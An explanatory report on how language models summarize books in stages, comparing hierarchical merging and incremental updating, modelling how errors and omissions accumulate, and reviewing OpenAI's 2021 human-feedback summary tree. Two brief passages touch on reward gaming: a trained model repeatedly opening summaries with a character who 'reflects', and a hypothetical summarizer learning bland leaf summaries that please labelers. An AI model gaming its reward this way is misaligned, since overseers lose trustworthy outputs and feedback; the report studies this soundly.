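# Faithfulness and coherence loss when language models summarize books in stages

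## How a model summarizes a book it cannot read in one call

Staged summarization lets a language model summarize a text too long to process at once. A program cuts the book into pieces, the model summarizes each piece in a separate call, and further calls combine the partial summaries until one short summary of the whole book remains. In the final call, the model works from earlier summaries and sees little or none of the book itself, so it usually can't recover details that earlier calls dropped or correct errors they introduced. Since 2021, researchers have been measuring how faithful and coherent the resulting summaries are, some because they want better summaries and others because one family of proposals for supervising very capable AI systems has the same structure as staged summarization.

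### Tokens and context windows

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that 100 tokens of English are about 75 words. Every model has a context window, which limits how many tokens of input and output combined it can handle in a single call. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for users of its Claude models, compares the window to working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text the model was trained on.

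Early models had to summarize books in pieces because their context windows were much smaller than a novel. GPT-3, OpenAI's main model of 2020, took 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, and the GPT-4 of 2023 took about 8,000 tokens. *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) defines a book-length text as one of more than 100,000 tokens. The 100 recent books in its dataset average 190,000 tokens, more than twenty times what GPT-4 could hold.

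Context windows have since grown large enough to hold all but the very longest novels, so one-pass summarization (giving the model the whole text in a single call) is now a real alternative. Anthropic's current models take a million tokens, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000, of which the input may fill 922,000. Staged methods are still useful, however. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, and a long series of novels or the working record of an AI agent can still exceed a million tokens.

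### Hierarchical merging

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to summarize whole books by building a tree of summaries. Chang and colleagues later reduced the method to a set of prompts that need no further training, and their version is easier to follow.

When a book of L tokens is much longer than a model's window of W tokens, the program cuts the text into non-overlapping chunks of about C tokens, where C is smaller than W, and ends every chunk at a sentence boundary. This produces roughly L/C chunks. With the 2,048-token chunks that Chang and colleagues used for most of their comparisons, a 190,000-token book yields 93 chunks.

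The model then summarizes each chunk in a separate call. These leaf summaries, at height 0, are the only summaries in the tree that the model writes with the book's text in the prompt. Next, the program takes as many consecutive leaf summaries as will fit in one prompt and has the model merge them into one shorter summary. The whole prompt must stay below W − G tokens, where G is the maximum summary length at that level, because the output needs room in the same window. For each later run of leaf summaries, the prompt also includes preceding merged summaries from the same level, so that the new summary can continue the story from where the last one stopped. Height 1 is complete once all the leaf summaries have been merged. The program then merges the height-1 summaries in the same way and repeats the process at each level until a single summary remains.

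In the 2021 version, Wu and colleagues gave the model earlier summaries at every level, including the leaves. In the later version, Chang and colleagues gave it only the chunk at the leaves, so it had to summarize a passage from chapter 30 without any record of who the characters were. They suspected this would hurt coherence, especially in novels that jump around in time or switch between narrators.

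### Incremental updating

That suspicion led them to try a second procedure, which works through the book in order. The model summarizes the first chunk. It then receives the second chunk with this summary and a prompt to update the summary with whatever is important in the new text. It repeats this step for each remaining chunk, keeping a single running summary of everything so far.

Chang and colleagues observed that the model kept adding to the running summary and tended not to remove anything, even when the updating prompt set a target length. So they added another prompt, which compresses the summary in a separate call whenever it exceeds its limit.

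The advantage of incremental updating is that the model reads each chunk after the first with a summary of the story so far. But with 93 chunks it revises that summary 92 times, not counting compressions, and it has to keep details from the first chunk through every revision. In a tree, the content of each chunk goes through only a few merges.

Both procedures are used in practice. LangChain, an open-source library for building language model applications, includes hierarchical merging under the name "map-reduce" and incremental updating under the name "refine". *Evaluating Character Understanding of Large Language Models via Character Profiling* (2024) compared both with one-pass summarization after models with context windows above 100,000 tokens had appeared, and *BookAsSumQA* (2025), a framework for evaluating book summaries, still used both. The compaction feature described in Anthropic's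 *Compaction overview* is similar to incremental updating. When a conversation grows long, the model replaces its older turns with a summary, and it can do so again when the conversation grows long again.

### A worked tree

In the trees Wu and colleagues built, each leaf covered about 600 tokens of text, and an average book had about 200 leaves. An average book was therefore about 120,000 tokens, or some 90,000 words, the length of an ordinary novel.

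| Height | Summaries | Input to each call | Longest summary allowed | Most text left at this height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | – | – | – | 120,000 tokens |
| 0 | about 200 | 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens | 25,600 tokens |
| 1 | about 20 | 10 to 13 leaf summaries | 192 tokens | 3,840 tokens |
| 2 | about 3 | up to 8 height-1 summaries | 384 tokens | 1,152 tokens |
| 3 | 1 | the height-2 summaries | 384 tokens | 384 tokens |

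The counts at heights 0 and 1 are averages from the paper, while the count of three summaries at height 2 is inferred from the group size. Trees usually had a height of 3, and a few were taller.

The window also holds earlier summaries. At a leaf, the 600-token passage and 128-token output leave about 1,300 of the 2,048 tokens, enough for ten full-length summaries of earlier leaves. Those ten cover some 6,000 tokens of the novel, so when the model summarizes a passage near the end, its prompt contains summaries of perhaps the preceding twentieth of the book and nothing from before that.

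Going from 120,000 tokens to 384 is a compression of a little over 300 to 1. Wu and colleagues raised the final limit from 192 tokens to 384 partway through the project, but typical summaries stayed much closer to 192, which would put the ratio near 600 to 1. Each step compresses the text far less. Wu and colleagues aimed for a factor of 5 to 10 per step, with less at the top, and the limits in the table work out to factors of about 4.7, 6.7, 3.3 and 3. The later GPT-4 summaries were longer, but so were the books. With hierarchical merging, Chang and colleagues got summaries averaging 779 tokens from books averaging 190,000, or about 240 to 1.

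If the final summary's 384 tokens were divided evenly among the 200 leaves, each 450-word passage would get just under two tokens, or about a word and a half. In practice the division is uneven. At twenty words to a sentence, the final summary has room for about fourteen sentences, so most of the 200 passages will contribute nothing identifiable to it. Because a summary tree discards most of the book, not every missing detail should count as a failure.

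### Amplification and HCH

OpenAI built this system to test techniques for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Wu and colleagues call their method a specific instance of iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* for tasks too large or too hard for any one person to perform or judge. A person breaks a question into subquestions, gives each to a copy of an AI model, and composes an answer from their answers. The developers train the model to predict what this team would answer, then repeat the process with the improved model. An idealized version is HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", which Pace, in *Humans Consulting HCH*, traces to a post by Christiano. In HCH, a person answers questions with the help of simulated copies of that person, who can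 each consult further copies, without end. Both arrangements form an amplification tree, in which many limited reasoners each split a task, hand out the parts and combine the results. Christiano and colleagues suggested that a person who could not take in, say, a hundred-page design document might look only at small parts of it and split the question until each piece depended on a few isolated facts. A summary tree is a small and rigid case of an amplification tree. The task at every node is "summarize this", a fixed rule determines the splits, and only short texts pass upward.

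### Faithfulness, coherence and coverage

Faithfulness is whether the statements in a summary are true of the source text. Wu and colleagues called it accuracy and made it one of the main criteria for their raters, along with coherence and coverage. Coherence is whether the summary makes sense as a whole to someone who reads it without the source. Coverage is how much of the important content in the source reaches the summary, and an omission is a failure of coverage. The raters also marked summaries down on coverage for including trivia, which is reasonable because a trivial detail in a 384-token summary takes space from something important.

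An invented novel will make the differences plain. Here is a sound summary of it:

> Ruth Pell, a harbour pilot, loses her licence after a ferry runs aground. She discovers that her brother Dennis, who dredges the channel, faked the depth charts. She testifies against him and gets her licence back.

This version is unfaithful:

> Ruth Pell, a harbour pilot, loses her licence after a ferry runs aground. She discovers that her brother Dennis, who dredges the channel, faked the depth charts. She keeps silent at the inquiry to protect him, and she never works as a pilot again.

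It reads as smoothly as the first, and only someone with access to the book could tell that the ending is wrong. An incoherent version might contain no false statement at all:

> Ruth Pell loses her licence. She testifies against Dennis. The charts were fake, and she gets it back.

A reader has no idea who Dennis is, which charts these were or what they had to do with a licence. Last, a failure of coverage:

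> Ruth Pell, a harbour pilot, loses her licence after a ferry runs aground. She moves in with her aunt, repaints the kitchen and takes up night fishing.

Suppose all of that happens in the novel. The summary is then faithful and perfectly readable, and it leaves out the plot.

Some of these failures take much more work to find than others. A rater can judge coherence from the summary alone, and Chang and colleagues' annotators needed about half an hour per summary. Checking faithfulness requires the book, but a checker can split the summary into atomic claims (single self-contained statements such as "Dennis faked the depth charts") and look each one up. To judge coverage, a rater has to know the whole book and judge what is important in it. Wu and colleagues' raters took more than 12 hours on average to read a book.

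"Source" can mean either the book or the summaries that a merge step takes as input. A merge step can reproduce its input summaries accurately and still produce a false statement about the book, if one of those summaries was already false. In this report, "faithfulness" means faithfulness to the book unless otherwise specified.

### Why the test books are new

All of these checks rely on the assumption that the model got the story from the text in its prompt, which isn't safe for a famous novel. *Speak, Memory* (2023) tested OpenAI's models on passages from 571 works of fiction published between 1749 and 2020, asking them to fill in a name that had been blanked out. People given only the passage score zero on this task. It found that GPT-4 had memorized a wide range of books, especially science fiction and fantasy, popular works in the public domain, and bestsellers.

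Study guides make memorization a bigger problem, because a model may have memorized a finished summary as well as the novel. BookSum, for some years the only public dataset for summarizing whole books, pairs classics from Project Gutenberg with summaries from websites such as CliffsNotes and GradeSaver. When Chang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the first few words of several of those summaries, it completed them. Wu and colleagues had found a similar problem with NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts. Without access to the texts, GPT-3 beat the published systems on every measure but one, where it came extremely close.

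A model's prior knowledge of a book can introduce errors into its summary or hide flaws in the summarizing procedure. Wu and colleagues renamed many of the characters in a Harry Potter book, including Voldemort, but the model still rendered "you-know-who" as Voldemort. Its summary of a prequel to the Hunger Games trilogy mentioned characters from the trilogy who do not appear in the prequel. A model that already knows a plot could also supply details lost in merging, and researchers would then credit the procedure with information that came from training. It is hard to say how often this happens. After inspecting their BookSum trees by hand, Wu and colleagues believed that the summaries mostly reflected the text of the books, though they could not rule out that BookSum titles were in the training data.

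The usual remedy is to test on books that are unlikely to be in the model's training data. Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, all published too late for GPT-3's training data. Chang and colleagues bought 100 books published within the past year, searched the web for summaries of them, and found only reviews, which tend not to reveal the plot. This is a decent safeguard with two drawbacks. Copyright prevented Chang and colleagues from releasing the books, so other researchers cannot simply rerun the test on the same files. The safeguard also weakens as newer models are trained on later data. OpenAI gives April 30, 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of GPT-6 Astra, about three years after most of those 100 books appeared, so anyone repeating the study with that model would need newer books.

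## Where errors can enter and how they could build up

When a final summary contains a mistake, the mistake may have started in any of a couple of hundred model calls, and readers can rarely tell which one from the finished text. A summary tree keeps its intermediate stages, so, as Wu and colleagues point out, a person with access to the tree can trace an individual statement back to the passage it came from. The source may be a leaf summary that misstated the book, a merge step that turned accurate summaries into an inaccurate one, or a call that wrote nothing false but left out something that mattered later.

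### Missing context at the leaves

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks the main character for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes it clear that the request is for a dance. The model that Wu and colleagues trained had little context beyond the passage, and it summarized this as a request for "her hand in marriage". On its own the phrase usually does mean marriage, so a better model with the same 600 tokens might well make the same mistake.

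Other faults the labelers reported fit this pattern. The model resolved pronouns wrongly, especially in long dialogues, and handled flashbacks badly. A leaf that begins halfway through a flashback may contain no sign that its events happened years earlier. Longer chunks should make such errors rarer. A leaf summary could also mark uncertain claims, and the labelers' guidelines did ask for uncertainty in square brackets, as in "[maybe]". But every later merge step would have to keep the hedge, and hedges are an obvious thing to cut when shortening a text.

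### Damage at a merge

A merge step combines short summaries from separate calls and can't check them against the book. Suppose the invented novel about Ruth Pell has a second harbour pilot. In one child summary "the pilot" threatened Dennis, and in the next "the pilot" lied at the inquiry. The merge step has to combine them without any way to check whether they are the same person. Wu and colleagues listed faults roughly in order of frequency and severity, with confusion between characters first. They suspected that concatenating summaries made this confusion worse.

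Shortening can also separate a reference from its antecedent. For example, a child summary might introduce Dennis as Ruth's brother and later say that "he" confesses. When the model writes the parent summary, it might drop the introduction as minor but keep the confession. Chang and colleagues quote a GPT-4 summary in which "a mysterious man" introduces the hero to something called Arrivalism, and the annotator asked who the man was.

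Child summaries may contradict each other, and a merge step that detects the conflict has nothing to check them against. GPT-4's summary of the novel *A History of Burning* described one character's parentage correctly in one place and incorrectly in another. Neighbouring chunks may also cover the same ongoing matter, so that the merged text reports it twice, as one summary did with a school's need for a new roof. Child summaries follow page order, which differs from the order of events in a novel with flashbacks, so a merge step that joins them with "then" and "later" can scramble the chronology.

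These examples all come from finished summaries. Chang and colleagues' annotators saw neither the books nor the intermediate stages, so it is plausible, but not established, that the merge steps caused the errors.

An error in one summary can spread to others at the same level as well as to higher levels. In Wu and colleagues' summary trees, each prompt includes earlier summaries from the same level, so a wrong name in one summary can reappear in the prompts for the next several. The model also works from its own flawed summaries, which differ from the ones it saw in training. Wu and colleagues expected this mismatch to grow later in the book and higher in the tree, but they didn't measure it systematically.

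### Leaving out what turns out to matter

Wu and colleagues give two examples of how a summary would miss something important even if the model read each chunk perfectly. In a mystery, the importance of an early detail may become clear only in a much later chapter. In another kind of novel, love or resentment builds through small moments that are each too minor to include in a chapter summary but together form a main theme of the book.

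*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes a communication problem similar to the mystery. One agent holds a table of K yes-or-no entries, and another has the index of the one entry that matters. If the table holder has to send a single message without receiving the index, a reliable message needs a number of bits proportional to K. If the other agent sends the index first, that takes ⌈log₂ K⌉ bits and the answer takes one, for a total of 7 bits when K is 64. A leaf summary is like the single message sent without the index, because it is written before it is clear which details the ending depends on.

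When Chu and Shen limited messages to 64 tokens, two Qwen models answered all 100 lookups if the question came first and 74 if it didn't. Putting the question first gave no advantage on tables of up to 64 entries when a compact code let the whole table fit into the message, but prose summaries have no such code.

Wu and colleagues tried something similar on a small scale. They added a question about the book to every prompt in the tree and judged that 29 of 100 final texts answered it correctly, compared with 10 of 100 ordinary summaries. Including partly correct and inferable answers, the figures are 37 and 22. They did the judging themselves, and some of the questions seemed to belong to the wrong books, but the improvement is in the direction the lookup task would suggest. The method needs a new tree for every question, and someone who wants a plain summary has no question to add to the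 prompts.

The thinly spread theme is a different problem, because no single leaf contains the answer. In another of Chu and Shen's examples, one agent is told which of two connectors a customer ordered, and the other is told which one arrived. If each reports only the probability of a match, both correctly report 50%, and the two reports together don't show whether the connectors match. In a fuller version of the task, combining such probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the specifications themselves gave it in all 60. Similarly, a model could truthfully write in its summary of every leaf of a novel that nothing much happened between two sisters, and the final summary could then miss a theme that develops across the whole book.

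Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate limits of this kind from plain mistakes. They write the share of the ideal score that a chunked procedure keeps as a product:

ρ = ρ_task × ρ_agg × ρ_model

Here ρ_task is the share that the best possible aggregator would reach from the best possible chunk outputs in the prescribed format. The factor ρ_agg covers the shortcomings of the actual aggregator, and ρ_model covers errors in the actual chunk outputs. If each factor is 0.9, the procedure keeps 73%. A better model can raise ρ_agg and ρ_model, but ρ_task depends on what the procedure requires each chunk output to contain. One of the paper's tasks is to find the second-smallest number in a long list. If each output contains only the chunk's second-smallest number, the answer can be lost even when every call is correct. Including the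 two smallest numbers from each chunk prevents this. For a mystery novel, nobody knows in advance what each output would need to include.

### A simple model of accumulation

Suppose that each rewriting keeps a given fact with probability r, whatever happened before. The fact then survives L rewritings with probability r^L. Suppose also that each rewriting corrupts a given claim with probability e, and that no later step corrects it. After L rewritings, the claim is corrupt with probability 1 − (1 − e)^L.

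If a book has 100 chunks and summaries are merged ten at a time, every fact goes through three rewritings, in a leaf summary, a height-1 summary and the final summary. If each rewriting keeps 95% of facts (r = 0.95), about 86% survive. With incremental updating, the content of the first chunk goes through an initial summary and up to 99 updates. After 100 rewritings at the same r, under 1% of it survives. The last chunk is rewritten only once, so the running summary should retain more from the end of the book.

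| r | Tree, any chunk | Running summary, first chunk | Running summary, average over all chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 86% | 0.6% | 19% |
| 0.99 | 97% | 37% | 63% |
| 0.999 | 99.7% | 90% | 95% |

In a tree, the number of times a passage is rewritten grows with the logarithm of the number of chunks, while in a running summary it grows in direct proportion. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis*, use this argument to recommend tree-shaped merging for passages retrieved to answer a question. Reducing N passages to M by merging one pair at a time can rewrite the same passage as many as N − M times, compared with about log₂(N/M) times in a tree. In their comparison, the tree brought only small gains. It improved one variant of their method by at least 4% on three question-answering datasets and the other by 0.5% to 1.5%, but did slightly worse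 on another dataset. The comparison is a weak test, because the one-at-a-time version chooses pairs by relevance and probably rewrites few passages anywhere near N − M times. Still, the measured differences are much smaller than the gap between 86% and 0.6%.

### Where the simple model fails

That gap depends on giving both procedures the same r, but their r values must differ if both have to produce a summary of the same length. Suppose each of the 100 chunks contains two facts worth keeping and the final summary has room for 40. Either procedure can then keep at most 20% of the 200 facts. The tree needs an average r of about 0.58 to get down to 40 facts in three rewritings. A full running summary has to drop about two of its 40 facts to fit two new ones from each chunk, so its r is about 0.95, and from the table it ends up with 19% of the facts. Both procedures keep almost the same number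 of facts, but the tree can draw them evenly from the whole book, while a running summary that drops facts indiscriminately keeps almost none from the opening.

The argument for trees holds up better for corruption, because length limits don't force a procedure to corrupt anything. If e is 2%, about 6% of the claims in the tree's final summary would be corrupt. The facts that survive in the running summary have been rewritten 19 times on average, and about 29% of them would be corrupt. This comparison assumes that condensing ten summaries into one is no more likely to corrupt a claim than a light update is, which is doubtful.

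An update may leave most of the running summary unchanged. If the new chunk is about Dennis, the model can copy the sentences about Ruth's childhood word for word, and their r for that step is close to 1. Most of the loss would then come from the separate compression calls. If the program compresses after every fifth update, material from the first chunk goes through about 20 compressions, and at r = 0.95 about 36% of it survives. Chang and colleagues found that longer chunks made the running summaries of Anthropic's Claude 2 more coherent, and they gave a similar reason, that longer chunks require fewer updates and compressions.

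Some facts are also more likely than others to survive a rewriting. If half the facts in a book have r = 0.999 and the other half have r = 0.9, the average is still about 0.95, and 86% survive three rewritings, as before. After 100 rewritings, 45% survive, compared with the 0.6% the simple formula gives, because nearly all the facts with r = 0.999 are still there.

Researchers studying AI agents have run into the same problem. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) models a long task as a series of steps with a constant, independent chance of failure, which gives the same exponential curve as r^L. Later fits seemed to show that the chance of failure falls as a task goes on. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same decline. So if an experiment finds that repeated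 rewriting does less and less damage, the reason may be that the fragile facts have already gone, not that the later rewritings are gentler. Zhao suggests running the same task several times, which for books would mean summarizing one book repeatedly and checking whether the same facts disappear each time.

Books usually repeat important facts. If a fact appears in m chunks and each copy survives with probability p, at least one copy survives with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m. With p at 20%, a fact that appears in ten chunks has an 89% chance of surviving. This estimate is somewhat optimistic because it treats the copies as independent, although they all go through the same final merge. In a running summary, a later mention can restore a fact that an earlier update dropped. Neither effect helps preserve a clue that appears only once.

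Repetition also allows a merge step to correct errors. If nine child summaries describe Dennis as Ruth's brother and one describes him as her husband, the merge can correct the mistake. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) make a related objection to applying (1 − e)^n to single tokens, which would mean that with a 1% error rate, a 100-token text is correct only 37% of the time. They argue that a small share of tokens, roughly 5% to 10%, accounts for most of the risk of error, and that later text can revise earlier mistakes. Their paper synthesizes other people's results and concerns tokens, so it's only an analogy here.

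The same analogy also gives a reason for pessimism. Arbuzov and colleagues expect a mistake at a key point to affect the text that follows, so that the model fluently continues from a wrong premise. If an early summary names the wrong murderer, the model may adjust later summaries to match when it is given that one as input. Majority correction then fails, because it needs the mistakes to differ from one another. These errors would cluster, leaving many summaries nearly free of errors and a few badly wrong, so an average error rate would describe neither group well.

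### What a merge step cannot recover

Information theory sets a limit on repair. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Let B be the book, S the child summaries and P the parent summary. If the merge step sees only S, the book can affect P only through S, and the three form a Markov chain, B → S → P. The data processing inequality then gives

I(B; P) ≤ I(B; S).

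A parent summary can't contain more information about the book than its child summaries do, however good the model is. It can still be more accurate than some of them, because when most of the child summaries get something right, the model can use those to correct the others. But it can't restore a detail that all of them dropped, except by a lucky guess.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply the inequality to messages between model calls. They prove that the lowest possible error rate with the full context is never higher than with the message alone, because anyone who has the full context can write the same message and apply the same rule for turning it into an answer.

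The inequality does not limit the parent summary if information from the book can reach it without passing through the child summaries. If the merge step can also read passages of B, the chain no longer holds, and the parent can include what the child summaries left out. Wu and colleagues considered letting labelers, and perhaps the model, consult the original text when summaries were confusing or contradictory. They did not try this because their models' context was too short and it would have made the task more complicated. A model that memorized the book in training can also draw on information missing from the child summaries.

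One call with the whole book will not necessarily beat a tree, because the proof compares ideal readers. Tran and Kiela add a version in which the single call makes poor use of a long context. The inequality still ranks the full text above the messages, but it no longer ranks the degraded text above them. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use encryption to show how a reader's limits matter. In principle an encrypted message contains everything that the plain text does, but a reader with limited computing power gets almost nothing from it, so decrypting it creates usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) finds this consistent with the data processing inequality, since processing only makes existing information easier to use. A good leaf summary might likewise make the information in a dense chapter easier to use. According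 to *PACE* (2026), Tran and Kiela's bound applies in practice only if both sides have the same total budget of reasoning tokens and the single call does not get worse as its context grows.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues conclude that if the loss from a single call grows faster than linearly with input length, and the loss from chunking grows at most linearly, then chunking must lose less beyond some length. Whether a novel is past that length for a given model has to be tested, and the answer will change as models improve.

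### Loss from shortness and loss from staging

Compression loss is what even the best possible summary of a given length loses from the book. Staging loss is the further damage from building the summary out of partial summaries. Isolating staging loss would require comparing a staged summary with one of equal length that the same model produced from a single pass making full use of the book. No model can use a whole book that well, so researchers have to compare against real one-pass summaries, which have losses of their own. The comparison then measures the net effect of staging, and either method can produce the better summary.

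Comparing summaries of different lengths would be unfair, because a longer summary has room for more of the book. Wu and colleagues therefore asked labelers how well each summary used its length.

Any short summary of a book leaves things out, so omissions are weak evidence about the effects of summarizing in stages unless the summaries being compared are the same length. False statements are better evidence, since a short summary can be entirely true. They still need to be compared with those in one-pass summaries, because a model can also make false statements when it summarizes a book in a single call.

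If summarizing in stages causes the loss, then at a fixed summary length, claims that were rewritten more times should be wrong more often, and the missing details should mostly be ones that the book mentions once. Running summaries should be weakest on the opening chapters, and including the source text in merge steps should help. If most of the loss comes from the summary being short, a one-pass summary of the same length should leave out much the same things.

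## The 2021 OpenAI system: human ratings of a trained summary tree

Wu and colleagues built their summary tree to find out whether people could train a model on a task too long for them to check directly. They estimated that one whole-book training example would take a labeler over 50 times as long as one example from a single node of the tree, so in the time spent on roughly 100,000 node-level labels, labelers could have summarized at most 2,000 books. The models are obsolete, but the results are still useful because people who had read the books scored the summaries, and Wu and colleagues described what went wrong at different heights in the tree.

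### Training on single nodes

The training method came from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which had applied it to Reddit posts. Labelers first wrote demonstrations, which are summaries for the model to imitate. Then the model wrote two summaries of the same text, and a labeler chose the better one. From many such comparisons a second model, the reward model, learned to score summaries so that the difference between two scores gives the log odds of a labeler's preference:

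P(labeler prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The predicted chance is 50% with equal scores and 73% with a one-point lead. In the last stage, reinforcement learning trained the summarizing model to produce higher-scoring outputs, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model trained on demonstrations. Despite the penalty, the model at one point kept opening its summaries with a character who "reflects". Partly for this reason, Wu and colleagues restarted each round of reinforcement learning from the latest supervised model.

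To get a training example at height 1, OpenAI ran an existing model on the leaves and gave its summaries to a labeler, who wrote or compared summaries of those summaries without consulting the book. A single model wrote the summaries at every height. Training rewarded each summary separately, without passing reward between nodes.

As a result, labelers may not penalize a summary for omitting a detail that only matters later. Suppose a leaf summary of the Ruth Pell novel leaves out that Dennis dredges the channel, which looks minor in chapter 3. The final summary then can't explain how he was able to fake the charts. The leaf summary still earns a high score because it summarizes its 600 tokens well. The final summary probably does too, because the labeler compares it with input summaries that already lack the detail. The model could learn which small facts to keep for later stages only from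 the labelers' own sense of what might matter.

Later work on running summaries suggests that this was a handicap. In *MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read scientific papers in up to 25 chunks while keeping a running summary of at most 500 tokens. A model then answered multiple-choice questions from the final summary alone, scoring one point for a right answer, minus a third of a point for a wrong one, and zero for declining to answer. Without training, the score was 31% of the possible points. Training on good example summaries raised it to 39%, while training on whichever single updates scored best in isolation lowered it to 29%. When the reward for the final answers also counted toward earlier updates, the score rose to 54%, and the full method, which added extra feedback on each update, reached 66%. On technical details that appeared only in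 early chunks, training on example summaries did worse than no training (12% against 17%), and the full method reached 49%.

Jeong and colleagues studied running summaries of papers, not summary trees of novels, and they picked the best single updates with an automatic score, where Wu and colleagues used human comparisons. Their experiment also suggests that errors need not accumulate over repeated updates. After 25 updates, only 0.5% of the untrained model's claims contradicted the source, compared with about 12% of the claims in the imitating model's final summaries. Jeong and colleagues attribute the imitating model's higher rate to errors compounding over those updates.

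### Ratings from people who had read the books

For the final evaluation, two labelers read each of the 40 popular books from 2020 and wrote a summary of it. They then rated the models' summaries, and each other's, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each model trained with reinforcement learning produced three summaries per book. Wu and colleagues could get different summaries from the same model by moving the chunk boundaries, even with random word choice turned off.

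The best model, which had 175 billion parameters, got a 6 on over 5% of its summaries and a 5 on over 15%. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), which announced the project, describes a 6 as similar to the average human-written summary. With three summaries for each of 40 books, 5% is about six summaries, so the model matched people only occasionally. On average, its summaries were significantly worse than the labelers' own. Labelers agreed nearly 80% of the time when comparing the quality of the model's summaries, so the ratings seem fairly dependable as relative judgments.

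One published summary rated 2 is of *In an Instant*, a novel about a girl called Finn who dies in a crash and watches over her family and friends as a ghost. In the summary, the crash kills Mo, who in the book is Finn's best friend and survives. Two paragraphs later, Mo appears at a wedding. The summary also makes Finn's brother, Oz, someone else's brother.

A high rating didn't guarantee faithfulness either. A summary of *Dear Edward* scored 6 out of 7 both overall and for accuracy. In it, Edward, the only survivor of a plane crash, receives a letter from Mark, another passenger, about money Mark has left him. According to a labeler's summary, Mark's brother gave Edward the money. The error is small and the summary is readable, so someone rating the whole summary could reasonably excuse the error or miss it.

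Summaries of nonfiction were rated higher than summaries of novels. Only six of the 40 books were nonfiction, but they ranked first, second, fourth, fifth, seventh and eleventh in average rating. Six books is a small sample, and Wu and colleagues give the result little weight, but it fits the view that plots are hard to summarize in pieces. A history or an autobiography may also lose less when a merge step can't connect a late chapter with an early one.

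### Why the whole scored lower than its parts

Whole-book summaries got significantly lower ratings than the summaries from any individual step of the tree. Wu and colleagues call this unsurprising, since the errors from every level end up in the final text. For example, if each of four steps kept 90% of the important content, the final summary would keep about 66%.

But labelers judged each individual step against the text the model had received, and the final summary against a book they had spent about 12 hours reading. Some of the gap in ratings could therefore come from the final summary's shortness. A reader who has just finished a long novel may find any 200-word account of it thin, even if it has no errors. Labelers were told to take each summary's length into account, which should have reduced this effect, but it is hard to know how well people can do that when a text has shrunk several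 hundredfold. The drop in ratings is consistent with errors accumulating across steps, but it doesn't show how much they accumulated.

Wu and colleagues give more direct evidence that quality fell at higher levels of the tree, where labelers rated the summaries they had to merge as less coherent. When labelers found these inputs less coherent, they also agreed less about which merged summary was better. Poor inputs therefore harmed both the finished summary and training, because the reward model had to learn from noisier comparisons. The paper gives no numbers for either finding, so the size of the decline is unknown.

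### Auto-induced distributional shift

Another difficulty at higher levels is that the model changes its own inputs. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. The paper's main example is a news recommender that changes what some users like and drives others away, so its audience comes to differ from the one in its data.

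In the summary tree, labelers compare height 1 summaries that were merged from leaf summaries written by an earlier version of the model. Training produces a new version that writes different leaf summaries, so when it runs the whole tree, its merge steps get inputs unlike those in the training data. Its merged summaries also differ from earlier ones, so the inputs at height 2 shift further. The same shift occurs along a level, because each prompt contains the model's own earlier summaries. Wu and colleagues therefore started with the opening leaves of each book and moved on to later and higher nodes only when the early summaries looked good enough.

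Some of the shift helped. More training at height 0 generally improved ratings at height 1, presumably because merge steps benefit from better input even when it is unfamiliar.

Krueger and colleagues were mainly worried about algorithms that learn to exploit such shifts. A recommender can raise its accuracy by making its users easier to predict. By the same reasoning, if rewards were passed down the tree, a summarizer might learn to write bland leaf summaries that are easy to merge into something labelers like. Separate rewards for each node remove that incentive, but they also remove the incentive to preserve details for later summaries.

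### Training on the full tree

Wu and colleagues found that models trained on the full tree got ratings on whole books comparable to those of models trained only on the first subtree, even though the full-tree models had practiced at every height. The first subtree consists of the first height-1 summary and the 10 to 13 leaves below it, which cover the opening 6,000 to 8,000 tokens of a book. The last full-tree model they trained was noticeably worse than the previous one at every height.

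Wu and colleagues offer several possible reasons without settling on one. They had barely tuned the training settings of the largest models because of the cost. The comparisons at higher levels were noisy. Leaves made up only about a third of the tasks in full-tree reinforcement learning, although roughly nine in ten nodes of an average tree are leaves. The best full-tree model lost some quality at lower heights and gained some at higher ones, which fits this last explanation, but the later model's decline at all heights doesn't fit it well. They also could not rule out a bug or bad luck in a single training run.

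The comparison suggests that merging summaries of summaries isn't a very different skill from merging leaf summaries, since a model trained only on the openings of books could do both. It doesn't show that merging is harmless, because a model can merge as well as its training allows and still lack the facts it needs.

### Answering questions from two levels of the tree

Wu and colleagues also tested how much useful information the summaries contained by having a separate question-answering model with 3 billion parameters use them to answer questions from NarrativeQA. The model received either the final summary or the summaries one level below it, joined end to end.

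They scored the answers with several automatic measures, including ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and a human reference answer, with gaps allowed. The score combines the shares of the answer and the reference that this sequence covers. If the reference is "Ruth's brother Dennis" and the answer is "her brother Dennis", each has three words and they share two, so the score is 67 out of 100. "Dennis the dredger" is also correct but scores 33. ROUGE-L is therefore a crude measure, better for comparing averages than for judging single answers.

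| Text given to the question-answering model | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
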